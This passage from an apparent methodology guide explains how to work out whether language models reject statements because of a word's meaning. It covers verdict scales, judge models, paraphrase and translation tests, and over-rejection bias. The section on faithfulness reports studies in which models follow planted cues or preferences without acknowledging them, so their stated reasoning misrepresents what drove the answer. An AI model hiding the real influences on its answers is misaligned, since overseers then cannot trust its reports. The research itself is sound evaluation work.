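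The models also used the scale very differently. With the two middle options added together, their answers divided roughly as follows:

| Model | Either middle option | "True" | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Sonar Pro | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 13% | 52% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6% | 54% | 40% |

All five models agreed on 328 claims, but never on "Mostly True" and only four times on "Misleading".

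Jordanov reasoned that only one option could be correct for each claim, so if the models disagreed, at least one was wrong. When kostaj posted the study on Hacker News, in a discussion titled *Five frontier LLMs disagree on 67% of 1k real-world fact-check claims*, a commenter called harpastum objected that a misleading claim can also be true or false. The programmer Simon Willison also criticised the labels there. Nobody had told the models how much error turns "mostly true" into "false", so the study partly tested how they interpreted "mostly" and "misleading".

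Jordanov accepts that a gap of two steps can come from an ambiguous scale. Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for the 21% of claims that drew both "True" and "False", but those may not all be disputes about facts. Three of the five models couldn't search the web, the claims were recent, and "cannot tell" wasn't an option, so a model without evidence had to guess.

Lenz repeated the exercise in July 2026 with new claims and five newer models, all able to search the web. Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks* describes a scale of five options, each with a short definition, and a prompt that asked for reasons before the verdict. The models disagreed on 63% of 997 claims, but only 3% of the claims received both "True" and "False". This result doesn't show that the definitions helped, because the models, claims, options and access to the web had also changed, and Lenz warns against comparing the two sets of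 numbers. Measuring the effect of the definitions would require testing the same models on the same claims, with and without the definitions.

The models still agreed less often in the middle of the scale. All five agreed about half the time when most of them chose "True" or "False", but 5% of the time when most chose "Mostly True". The definition of that option, "largely accurate with minor caveats or omissions", leaves each model to judge which caveats or omissions are minor.

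Defining verdict options such as "Mixed" doesn't settle what the words in the statement mean. The five models gave four different verdicts on "Chickens existed before chicken eggs existed." That statement is true if a chicken egg is an egg that a chicken laid, but false if it is an egg that a chicken hatched from.

The verdict options can also make a model appear to reject the statement about the firm. A prompt reproduced in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) defines "half true" as partially accurate but leaving out important details or taking things out of context. A model could count all 525 people, accept that "employed" covers them, and choose "half true" because the statement omits the agency's role. If software records every verdict except "true" as a rejection, the tester may look for a disagreement over "employed" that doesn't exist. The same prompt has a "no verdict" option,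 which Jordanov's lacked, for statements without enough information.

Models may not use a verdict option even when it is well defined. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested models on 150 claims that, according to the answer key, had evidence both for and against them. The prompt explained in detail when to answer "conflicting", told the models not to pick a side in such cases, and gave three examples of the label's use. Four recent models still answered "supports" or "refutes" on 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims. A panel of three models, deciding by majority, did so on 18.7%.

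One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refutes", with an average confidence of 0.96. Xu also asked models separately whether the evidence was two-sided. Two of them recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had picked a side, so their verdicts did not reliably show how they had read the evidence. Nobody has independently checked the "conflicting" labels, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

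### The question the model answers

A model can also answer a different question from the one the tester asked. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) used a benchmark called KaBLE to study whether models distinguish facts from what people know or believe. The full study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covered 13,000 questions and 24 models.

In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), researcher James Zou gives an example in which he tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The model explains that the 10% figure is a myth and doesn't acknowledge his belief. But if Zou had said this sincerely, the statement "Zou believes that humans use only 10% of their brains" would be true even though the belief itself is false.

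Models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, according to Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). The same models were about 91% accurate at checking facts. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that...", their accuracy fell by only 1.6%.

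Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, looked for the cause. They gave ten open-weight models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with 500 true claims and 500 false ones in place of X. They also replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. The correct answer was always "yes".

With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones, and with "vaguely remember" it was 50 points higher. With "seriously doubt", accuracy was instead 14 points higher for false claims, as one would expect if the models were correcting people who doubted something true.

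The models' written reasoning also supports this. In about 43% of a sample of 9,000 responses, the models checked whether X was true. On false claims, responses with this check were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for responses without it. For example, Gemma 3 12B was asked whether the user supposed something about the First Crusade. It took the question to be whether the claim was true, corrected the name of the pope, and answered "no".

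Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions, because the wording of a prompt could affect both the reasoning and the answer. On false claims with "believe" and three similar expressions, accuracy was 48.3% with the original prompt, 37.2% when they told the models to check the facts, and 80.7% when they told the models that fact-checking was not their job.

The correct answer in this test was always "yes", so any instruction that made a model more likely to say "yes" would have raised its score. Nguyen and Salim leave questions whose correct answer is "no" to future work. But the instruction to check facts lowered accuracy by 11 points on false claims and by only 2 on true ones, which fits their explanation better than a general reluctance to say "yes".

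Nguyen and Salim also intervened inside the models, reducing the weight each gave to the words of the claim while it wrote its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B this raised accuracy on false claims from 59% to 71%. When the question was whether the claim was true, so that "no" was correct, accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%, so a bias towards "yes" can't explain most of the gain. The change did not clearly help the other nine models. They tested no closed models, and some of the larger open models rarely made the mistake even without the intervention.

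A similar confusion could arise with the statement about the firm. Asked to judge "According to its annual report, the firm employed more than 500 people", a model might assess the firm's actual headcount and answer "false", even if the report contains exactly that figure. Or a tester might want to know whether a passage supports a statement, while the model rejects the statement based on what it learned in training. Neither rejection would show how the model understood "employed". Stating the task in the prompt is an easy precaution, and the KaBLE results suggest that it can matter a great deal.

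### A checklist for a testable statement

Before running any test, the tester can write down the following:

| Item | What to settle | For the invented firm |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Which cases the disputed word covers | "Employed" includes agency workers |
| Scope | Which people, places or things the statement is about | The firm itself, without subsidiaries; each part-timer counts as one person |
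| Date | The day or period | 31 December 2024, not an average for the year |
| Threshold | The exact number, and how to treat rounding | At least 501 people |
| Source of the definition | Where the definition comes from | The source's own definition, copied word for word |
| Question | What the model has to judge | Whether the statement is true, given the passage |
| Verdict options | When each label applies | "True" above 500, "false" at 500 or below, "not enough information" if the passage doesn't settle the total |

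In the first round, the prompt should include the scope, date, threshold, question and verdict options, but not the definition of "employed" or its source. The disputed word is then the only part of the statement the model has to define for itself.

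## Reading the model's stated reasons

The easiest way to investigate a rejection is to read the model's rationale, which it has usually written already. Suppose a model rejects the statement about the invented firm and writes, "The 95 agency workers are employees of the agency, so the firm employed 430 people." It has the facts right, so it probably misread the word "employed". If it writes that the agency workers were there in 2023, it probably has the year wrong. But it may write only that 430 is less than 500, which is consistent with either error.

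Some features of a rationale are worth looking for:

| Feature | Example for the firm | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts, with some cases left out | "There were 95 agency workers, but they don't count as employed" | Meaning |
| A condition that the statement doesn't contain | "Only permanent staff are employed by a firm" | Meaning |
| A contrast between two similar words | "The firm used these workers rather than employing them" | Meaning |
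| A date or number that differs from the passage | "The 95 agency workers were there in 2023" | Facts |
| A complaint that the passage leaves something out | "The passage mentions no workers besides the 430" | Missing evidence, or a misread passage |
| The result alone | "430 is less than 500" | Unknown |

A tester with thousands of rejections can't read every rationale, but a second model, known as a judge model, can sort them.

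### Nine models and one judge

Allen and Groth's experiment, which found a dispute about meaning in about 40% of rejections, used this method. It drew on T-REx, a dataset that matches Wikidata triples to the Wikipedia abstracts that express them. A triple consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "chocolate, made from material, sugar". Allen and Groth drew 100 abstracts at random from a set of 10,000, then drew 250 of the triples matched to them. Each model reasoned step by step before giving its verdict, and GPT-4o was the judge model.

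They ran the experiment in the first week of July 2024. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Triples rejected, of 250 | Rejections that GPT-4o attributed to meaning | As a share of rejections | As a share of all triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 10 | 38% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4 (preview version) | 33 | 16 | 48% | 6.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42 | 11 | 26% | 4.4% |
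| Claude 3 Opus | 51 | 14 | 27% | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52 | 16 | 31% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71 | 28 | 39% | 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75 | 29 | 39% | 11.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 78 | 29 | 37% | 11.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 126 | 66 | 52% | 26.4% |
| All nine | 554 | 219 | 40% | 9.7% |

Allen and Groth report the share of all triples, which ranges from 4.0% to 26.4%, but explaining a given rejection requires the share of rejections. The pooled share is 40%, falling to 36% without Mistral 7B, the weakest model, which supplied 66 of the 219 cases.

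The 554 rejections also cover at most 250 different triples, because all nine models judged the same set. One badly named relation could therefore produce nine rejections. GPT-4o answered a yes-or-no question about meaning, so the other 335 rejections are not all factual disagreements. Some may come from missing evidence or poor reasoning.

Besides the lack of human checks, Allen and Groth acknowledge that an apparent dispute about meaning could have been another error, such as a misunderstood passage, and that 250 triples is a small sample. They planned a larger version in which people would read a summary of the Wikipedia page and a statement made from the triple. Anyone who disagreed with the statement would say whether they disputed the facts or the meaning of a word. Neither that version nor a replication with newer models seems to have appeared by December 2026.

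Related studies don't measure how often models misread the words of a statement. In *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, Adam and Kliegr (2024) had Llama 3 70B check 1,719 true biomedical statements against research abstracts, and it confirmed only 44% of them. The prompt offered three answers: the text proved the statement, the text contained some indications that it was true, or the statement definitely could not be inferred from the text. Adam and Kliegr counted the middle answer as negative to avoid confirming anything false. The 56% it didn't confirm therefore includes statements for which it found some support, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often it misread a word.

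### James II and the chocolate

Allen and Groth give two rationales by Claude 3 Haiku as examples of disagreement about meaning. Neither is as clear as the imaginary rationales about the firm.

In the first case, the model rejected the triple "James II of England, followed by, Mary II of England". After its verdict, it correctly wrote that James lost the throne in 1688 and that his daughter Mary replaced him, ruling jointly with her husband William III, with no sign that it had misread the passage. It then concluded that Mary "did not immediately follow James II, but rather replaced him as the monarch." This is the best evidence of a dispute over a word, because the model accepted what happened and objected only to calling it "following". But its last sentence explained that "followed by" implies that Mary succeeded James directly, and denied that she did. That contradicts its statement that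 she replaced him, since someone who replaces a monarch has ordinarily succeeded him directly.

The denial could be factual. James fled in December 1688, and Parliament offered William and Mary the crown the following February, so England had no monarch for about two months. Because of that gap, a model could deny that Mary followed "immediately" while using the word in its usual sense. But the rationale doesn't mention the gap, and Allen and Groth's explanation fits more of the text. They take the model to mean that another Wikidata relation, "replaced by", describes the events better.

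Wikidata's own definitions partly support the model. CityGraph's *followed by (P156)*, a copy of the Wikidata description on a New York University Abu Dhabi site, defines the relation as the next item in a series. It tells editors to use "replaced by" when something has taken the subject's place, as with political offices. CityGraph's *replaced by (P1366)* likewise reserves "followed by" for additions to a series, such as the next book. Neither description was in the prompt that Allen and Groth describe. The triple may also be older than the advice, and both relations have "successor" as an alternative name. Still, a tester who looked up the source definition would hesitate to call this a misreading. The rejection counts as wrongful only because Wikidata contains the triple, which its editors might prefer to change.

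The chocolate rationale begins with the verdict and a description of how makers roast and grind cacao seeds. The model then writes that there is no mention of sugar as a material that chocolate is made from. On its own, that sentence is a complaint about missing evidence. But in the next sentence, which begins "In fact", the model writes that makers add sugar to create sweet chocolate, but that it is not a primary ingredient. So either the model has contradicted itself, or it doesn't regard something added to chocolate as a material that chocolate is made from.

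The second explanation is more charitable, and the word "primary" supports it, since the triple contains no such condition. CityGraph's *made from material (P186)* describes the relation as covering any material that a thing "is made of or derived from", and lists "ingredient" and "ingredients" as alternative names. By that definition, the triple is true unless the chocolate contains no sugar at all, so if the model excluded secondary ingredients, it misread the relation.

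But the disagreement may be over "chocolate" rather than "made from". The model distinguishes chocolate from sweet chocolate, and if it takes "chocolate" to mean unsweetened ground cacao, then sugar is not an ingredient at all. That would also be a disagreement about meaning, so GPT-4o could have classified it correctly without identifying the right word. In that case, defining "made from" would not change the verdict.

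### How well a judge sorts reasons

If two short rationales leave this much room for argument, the categories that a judge uses matter a great deal. An earlier study shows what happens when they are too broad. Allen and Groth (2024), in *Evaluating Class Membership Relations in Knowledge Graphs using Large Language Models*, asked whether things belonged to classes, for example whether a certain man was a Romanian international rugby player. The prompt included a description of the class and of the thing. Seven models took part, and one of the two researchers went through the 213 cases in which the best of them, a version of GPT-4, disagreed with the database. He assigned each a cause:

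| Cause | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The description lacked the necessary information | 62 | 29.1% |
| The database lacked a correct entry | 34 | 16.0% |
| The database contained an incorrect entry | 53 | 24.9% |
| The model reasoned incorrectly | 64 | 30.0% |

The database was at fault in about 41% of these cases, which is a good reason to check the answer key. But "incorrect reasoning" covers hallucination (making up facts), misinterpreting the definition of the class and misinterpreting the description of the thing. If the firm had been in this study, a model that put the agency workers in the wrong year and a model that ignored a definition of "employed" would both have been counted among the 64, so the published counts can't be used to tell these errors apart.

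Better categories don't guarantee that a judge will apply them as people would. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, studied this with wrong answers to maths problems in eleven languages. Claude Sonnet 5, the judge, checked for several kinds of failure, including one in which a model notices a necessary detail and later drops or misuses it. Native speakers of each language judged 179 of the same responses.

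Beesetty measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two judges would reach by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If two judges each choose 80% of rejections at random and attribute them to meaning, they will agree on about 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of all rejections, and kappa will be about 0, compared with 1 for perfect agreement.

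The judge and the native speakers had a kappa of 0.932 on whether an answer was correct, but only 0.093, barely better than chance, on whether a wrong answer showed the dropped detail. People could apply that category more consistently. When a second native speaker for each language reviewed the responses, the two groups of people had a kappa of 0.659. The main problem was the judge's instructions. When the same model was given the people's instructions word for word, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636. GPT-4o's 40% could be just as sensitive to how Allen and Groth worded the question, and nobody has tried another wording.

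Beesetty also found that 50.1% of the failures contained evidence for more than one category. The program gave each failure a single label by checking the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Changing only that order raised the dropped-detail category from 26.4% of failures to 76.4%. The chocolate rationale would have the same problem, since one sentence suggests missing evidence and the next suggests a dispute over a word. A judge should therefore be allowed to choose several causes, or none.

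The judge wrongly attributed some errors to the models. The Bengali and Chinese translations of one problem lacked a clause that the correct answer depended on. The models solved the problem as translated, and the judge treated the mismatch with the correct answer as a failure of reasoning.

A judge model's agreement with people also depends on how difficult the questions are. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), a study of questions that require several facts, compares a judge model's sorting of errors into categories with people's. Agreement was above 90% on a simple set of questions, but on a harder set it fell as low as 53.3% for the errors of one small model. A tester who wants to use a judge's counts first has to compare a sample of its classifications with human ones, and can then correct the counts for the judge's errors.

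### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

Even a perfect judge classifies only what the model wrote, and the model may have rejected the statement for some other reason. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires a faithful explanation to identify every factor that made an important difference and correctly describe how those factors worked together. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility. An explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still leave out what influenced the answer.

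Nobody can read a model's true reasons directly, so researchers usually introduce a reason themselves. They ask a question, then ask it again with a cue that favours a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor prefers option C. If the model switches to C, the cue presumably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. *CRoS* (2026) describes the scoring, which counts only the answers that switched to the suggested one. If a model answers 100 questions correctly without the cue, switches to the suggested wrong answer on 40 of them when the cue is present, and acknowledges the cue's influence in 30 of those 40 explanations, it scores 30/40 = 75%.

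In early tests, models often failed to mention what had influenced their answers. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that biased prompts changed models' answers without the models mentioning the bias in their reasoning (recounted in Young 2026, *Lie to Me*). In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a cue had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

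Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a cue and then with each of six kinds of cue. In 10,276 cases, the model changed its answer to the one the cue suggested. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the cues presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those stating that the model had chosen the same answer before.

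These percentages also depend on the judging method. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave 82.6% overall. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Young's main judge, nearly twice Chen's figure. Young suggests that more explicit cues, changes to the model and a looser standard of acknowledgment may explain the difference.

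A rough keyword count found mentions of the cue in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, but it could also arise because final answers are short. A keyword count can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a tester with access to the chain of thought should read it as well as the few sentences that accompany the verdict.

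Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, used a stricter standard and more recent models. They checked whether a model's reasoning recorded a decision to follow the cue, because a model can mention a cue without recording that decision. The cues were people's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics. In one scenario, a county board was voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees. The preference appeared in either the user's message or a tool's output. It was either summarized plainly or left for the model to infer from raw material, such as emails.

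All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models to name the source of everything relevant narrowed the gap between tool and user for seven models and widened it for four.

Gema and colleagues then tested whether another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, could detect when an answer had followed a preference. Given one answer that followed a preference and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 72% of the time. Showing it the chain of thought as well raised that figure by at most two percentage points, and made no detectable difference when the preference came from a tool.

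Neither study measures how often a rationale hides a disagreement about meaning, so their percentages don't apply to the firm example. Neither planted a definition, and a model's usual reading of "employed" comes from its training, so a tester can't remove it to see what changes, as they could with a cue. The studies do show that when a rationale doesn't mention an influence, that is little evidence that the influence was absent. A model that excludes agency workers because of how it reads "employed" may write only that the firm had 430 people. Nothing in the prompt would have stated that reading, much as nothing stated the preferences that Gema's models had to infer. A tester therefore still has to test for a dispute over a word when the rationale shows no sign of one.

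### Whether a stated reason makes a difference

A rationale can also contain a reason that didn't affect the answer. *RFEval* (2026) separates two requirements. The reasoning has to support one position from start to finish, and changing the reasoning has to change the answer. The chocolate rationale arguably fails the first requirement, and the James II rationale has a similar problem. Even a consistent rationale could fail the second.

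Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested stated reasons directly. Small open models chose between several candidates, each with a short profile, and explained what was missing from the profile of one they had ruled out. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B ruled out the film *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to the profile saying that the director had died in 2010. This was false for that film, but it supplied the missing detail, and the model then chose *The Hole in the Wall*. Adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length didn't change the original choice.

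In one version of the experiment, which had 387 cases, the missing fact changed the model's choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did. Among cases where only one of the two changed the choice, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. But the effect did not hold up in a second version with other models or in a third with more candidates. The strongest result was that an irrelevant sentence drew models towards a candidate more when Rastogi added it to the profile they had complained about than to one they hadn't mentioned. Adding any text to that profile had some effect, so a verdict that changes after a tester answers the model's complaint doesn't prove that the complaint was the cause.

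In about 32% of the specific complaints in a pilot, the model said something was missing that was in the profile. Claude 3 Haiku similarly said it found no mention of sugar and then described it. Models named a missing fact in 20.8% of cases without being asked for one and in 72.5% when asked, while their accuracy stayed at about 68%. A tester who asks "Which word do you object to?" can likewise expect the model to name a word, even if no word was the problem.

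Explanations are more informative about larger patterns in a model's behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether other models could better predict a model's answers to altered versions of a question when they saw its explanation. Explanations helped for every model in the study, and for the best ones they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. An incomplete explanation can therefore still contain information about how the model will treat the next case, which is what a tester needs to know about "employed".

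A tester can also obtain reasons by asking the model for the smallest edit to the statement that would reverse its verdict. One model might add "including agency workers", and another might change the date. The tester can then submit the edited statement in a fresh conversation to see whether the verdict changes. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues tried this on other tasks with ten models from two older families in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026). The larger models were much more likely to propose edits that worked. Kalyvas and colleagues consider such edits useful evidence but advise checking their reliability for each model.

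### From a rationale to a hypothesis

A model's rationale can suggest which word to test, but it is too unreliable to settle the diagnosis. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different explanations for the same input on different runs, and that asking for an explanation may itself influence the decision. It therefore makes sense to collect several rationales and check that the model still rejects the statement when it isn't asked for reasons. If eight out of ten rationales exclude the agency workers because the agency employs them, "employed" is the first word to test. If the reasons keep changing while the verdict stays the same, the tester has little basis for preferring any of them.

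An evaluator should record each suspicion with the sentence that prompted it and a prediction that follows from it. The chocolate triple raises at least two suspicions. If the model limits "made from" to main ingredients, it should also reject "Bread is made from yeast." If it takes "chocolate" to mean unsweetened cacao, it should accept both that sentence and "Milk chocolate is made from sugar." For James II, if the model distinguishes following from replacing, it should accept "Mary II replaced James II as monarch." If its objection is the two months without a monarch, it should reject "Mary II replaced James II immediately."

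## Rewording the statement and removing the disputed term

When a model's rationale draws attention to a word such as "employed", a tester can replace the word and see whether the verdict changes, or remove it and ask about the underlying facts. Neither test gives the model a definition of the word, so both are best done before the tester adds one to the prompt.

### Neutral and targeted paraphrases

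A targeted paraphrase replaces the suspected word, such as "employed", and leaves the rest of the statement alone. If the model's verdict changes, the replaced word may not be the cause, because models sometimes change their verdict even when the new wording means the same thing. The tester therefore also needs neutral paraphrases, which keep the suspected word and reword the rest, to measure how often rewording alone changes the verdict.

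| Kind | Wording |
|---|---|
| Original | The firm employed more than 500 people at the end of 2024. |
| Neutral | At the end of 2024, the company employed over 500 people. |
| Neutral | The number of people the firm employed at the end of 2024 was above 500. |
| Targeted | The firm had more than 500 people working for it at the end of 2024. |
| Targeted | The firm had a workforce of more than 500 people at the end of 2024. |

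The replacement wording has to keep the statement true by the source's standard while making the rival reading less likely. "Working for it" does this because it covers agency workers more naturally than "employed" does. "On its payroll" would make the statement false, since only 430 people were on the payroll.

A model that leaves agency workers out of "employed" will probably accept most of the targeted paraphrases. A model that puts the 95 workers in the wrong year should keep rejecting them. The tester runs each paraphrase several times, takes the majority verdict, and calculates a flip rate for each set:

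flip rate = (paraphrases that change the verdict) / (paraphrases in the set).

Suppose there are 20 paraphrases of each kind, and the model switches to "true" on one neutral paraphrase (5%) and 16 targeted ones (80%). Rewording alone changes the answer about 5% of the time, so the suspected word probably explains most of the other targeted switches. If replacing that word made no difference, chance would produce a gap this wide about once in a million tries. Small sets are much less conclusive. With ten paraphrases of each kind, chance alone would produce a result at least as lopsided as one neutral switch and four targeted switches about 15% of the time.

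| Neutral flip rate | Targeted flip rate | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The word probably affects the verdict, which suggests a disagreement about meaning |
| Low | Low | The word may not be the cause, or the model may read the replacement in the same narrow way |
| High | High | The verdict is too unstable for this test |
| High | Low | The replacement may exclude the disputed cases even more clearly than the original word |

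These calculations treat every paraphrase as a separate piece of evidence. If all 20 targeted paraphrases contain "working for it", they mostly test one phrase 20 times, so the tester should use several different replacements for the disputed term. It also helps to have some neutral paraphrases that swap a single word nobody suspects, such as "company" for "firm". Otherwise the two sets differ in the kind of edit as well as in the word edited.

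### How often verdicts change anyway

The neutral flip rate varies so much between models and tasks that a tester can't use a figure from another study. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from four benchmarks, two on facts and two on mathematics, using deterministic decoding, the equivalent of temperature zero. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rewording hardly affected GPT-4.1's overall score. The accuracy of its most common answer across all the wordings was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy on the original questions.

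But many individual grades changed, and the changes cancelled out in that score. For 13.9% of the questions, GPT-4.1's grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) on the original wording differed from its most common grade across the wordings. On one set of maths problems, the figure was only 3.1%. Across all models and benchmarks, it reached about 23%, and up to 47.6% of the sets of paraphrases produced conflicting grades. The highest figures came from small models, and all 13 models are now dated. Some of the changes may be noise, since verdicts can vary at temperature zero even when the prompt is identical.

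The firm example is closer to the task in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026), in which 11 open-weight models judged whether a table or figure from a scientific paper supported a claim. Another model had rewritten the claims, for example by correcting the grammar, or inserted a single word. Each model judged every version ten times, and the majority verdict changed on 2.4% to 16.8% of claims, depending on the model and the kind of rewrite. Correcting the grammar changed 2.9% to 11.3% of the verdicts on claims that the evidence supported.

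Some of those changes were justified. Asking for a more cautious tone made the models readier to accept claims, including false ones, possibly in part because it often changed the claims themselves. For example, "roughly 13%" is true of more values than "13%". *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) similarly notes that a rewrite can alter the strength of a claim, so someone needs to check the meaning separately.

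People find it hard to judge whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. Four researchers compared some of the rewrites with the originals and judged that 81.8% kept their meaning. But one researcher found a change of meaning in 4.7% of the rewrites they judged, and another in 32.7%. The results also depend on the style of rewriting. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), a model checked whether each reworded claim still answered the same yes-or-no question as the original. It passed 97.2% of claims in an authoritative style but only 80.8% of those that appealed to consensus, perhaps because "most experts agree that X" is a different claim from X.

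Wu and colleagues told their annotators, in doubtful cases, to imagine all the evidence that might turn up and ask whether any of it would support one version but not the other. "The firm employed about 500 people" fails because a headcount of 495 would support it but not the original. "At least 500" fails because a headcount of exactly 500 would do the same. "Over 500" passes. Here, the tester has to apply the rule twice, once counting agency workers as employed and once leaving them out, because a neutral paraphrase should match the original under both readings.

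Even a careful rewrite can remove an ambiguity that nobody had noticed. One claim in the study by Wu and colleagues was that there were "more bacterial categories in clinical samples than cultures by media". Qwen3-VL-8B accepted it in none of ten runs, but in nine of ten after a rewrite compared the categories in the samples with those found through culture media. The original can also mean that there were more categories than cultures. Such a large change after a neutral paraphrase is a reason to check whether the tester has suspected the wrong word.

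### Translation

Translation replaces every word, including the disputed one. A German translator of the statement about the firm might choose *beschäftigt* or *angestellt*, and the second more strongly suggests a contract with the firm itself. If the model rejects the English statement and accepts the German one, the difference may come from that choice. Even an accurate translation of a true statement may be false.

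*Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a survey about "knowing how" to do something. In one story, a person who has never skied learns about skiing from textbooks and videos. 19% of English speakers said this person knew how to ski, compared with 68% of Japanese speakers who answered in Japanese. In another story, someone gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without training. For this story, 79% of English speakers and 17% of Japanese speakers said the person knew how to sing.

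Mizumoto and colleagues conclude that the English and Japanese expressions stand for different concepts. If so, a statement can be true in English while its correct translation is false in Japanese. Bad translation doesn't seem to explain their findings, because when they had DeepL and ChatGPT-4o translate such sentences in both directions, the results were mostly "know how" sentences. A general cultural habit of giving or withholding credit for knowledge doesn't seem to explain them either, since the two stories produced large differences in opposite directions.

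In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot matched the majority of human speakers of each language on both stories, in all five runs. ChatGPT-4o always answered "no", even though both products used the same underlying model. So Copilot, whose answers differed between languages, was arguably the one using the words correctly. Those chatbots are long out of date, but a translation test would have the same difficulty even with a perfect model, because a verdict that changes between languages may be right in both.

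Changing the language can also make a model more likely to answer "true" or "false" in general. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 true statements from Wikidata and made four false versions of each by swapping in the wrong person, place or thing. They tested five models on all the statements in eight languages. The results for two of the models in English and Korean are below, with the four kinds of false statement averaged.

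| Model | Language | True statements accepted | False statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | English | 58.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Korean | 21.6% | 77.3% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | English | 80.1% | 72.3% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Korean | 88.4% | 27.2% |

LLaMA 3.1 accepted nearly everything in Korean, including most of the false statements, so a tester who looked only at true statements would think it was better in Korean than in English. Qwen3-14B, by contrast, accepted far fewer true statements in Korean and rejected somewhat more false ones, which Park and colleagues attribute to a bias towards "false". They also counted "unsure" answers as wrong, so Qwen3-14B didn't call every true statement it failed to accept false. These are small models, and the effect may be weaker in larger ones. But a translation test needs false statements to distinguish a problem with one word from a change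 in how readily the model agrees.

### Models that say "false" too often

The same problem can arise entirely in English. Catalán Gris and Gerdes, in *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, tested GPT-5.2 on 235 statements from research articles on syntax, each paired with a false counterpart. The model rejected 92% of the false statements, but also about 48% of the true ones. A rejection from such a model is weak evidence that a particular word caused it, because the model might have rejected almost any statement on the subject.

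Catalán Gris and Gerdes think caution explains the result better than a lack of knowledge, and some of their evidence fits this. When GPT-5.2 was given a true statement and a false one and had to pick the more accurate, it chose correctly 73% to 81% of the time. It therefore seems to have identified some true statements that it would have rejected on their own. The comparison is loose, though, because picking at random would be right half the time. When both statements were true, the model picked the second 61% of the time, so position also affected its choices.

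A model that doesn't know the answer and guesses "false" would also reject many true statements, and the prompt offered only two verdicts. Catalán Gris and Gerdes add that truth in linguistics partly depends on which theory one adopts, so some of the rejections may be disputes over technical terms. The 48% probably has all these causes. It also depends on the format. When GPT-5.2 judged statements in lists of ten, it rejected only 31.5% of the true ones, but its rejection rate for false ones also fell, to 80.9%. Neutral and targeted paraphrases therefore need to appear in exactly the same format.

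To check for this bias, a tester can give the model contrasting versions of each statement. For the firm, changing the number is enough:

| Number employed at the end of 2024 | By the source (525) | A model that counts 430 | A model that always answers "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | True | False | False |
| 500 or fewer | False | True | False |
| More than 400 | True | True | False |
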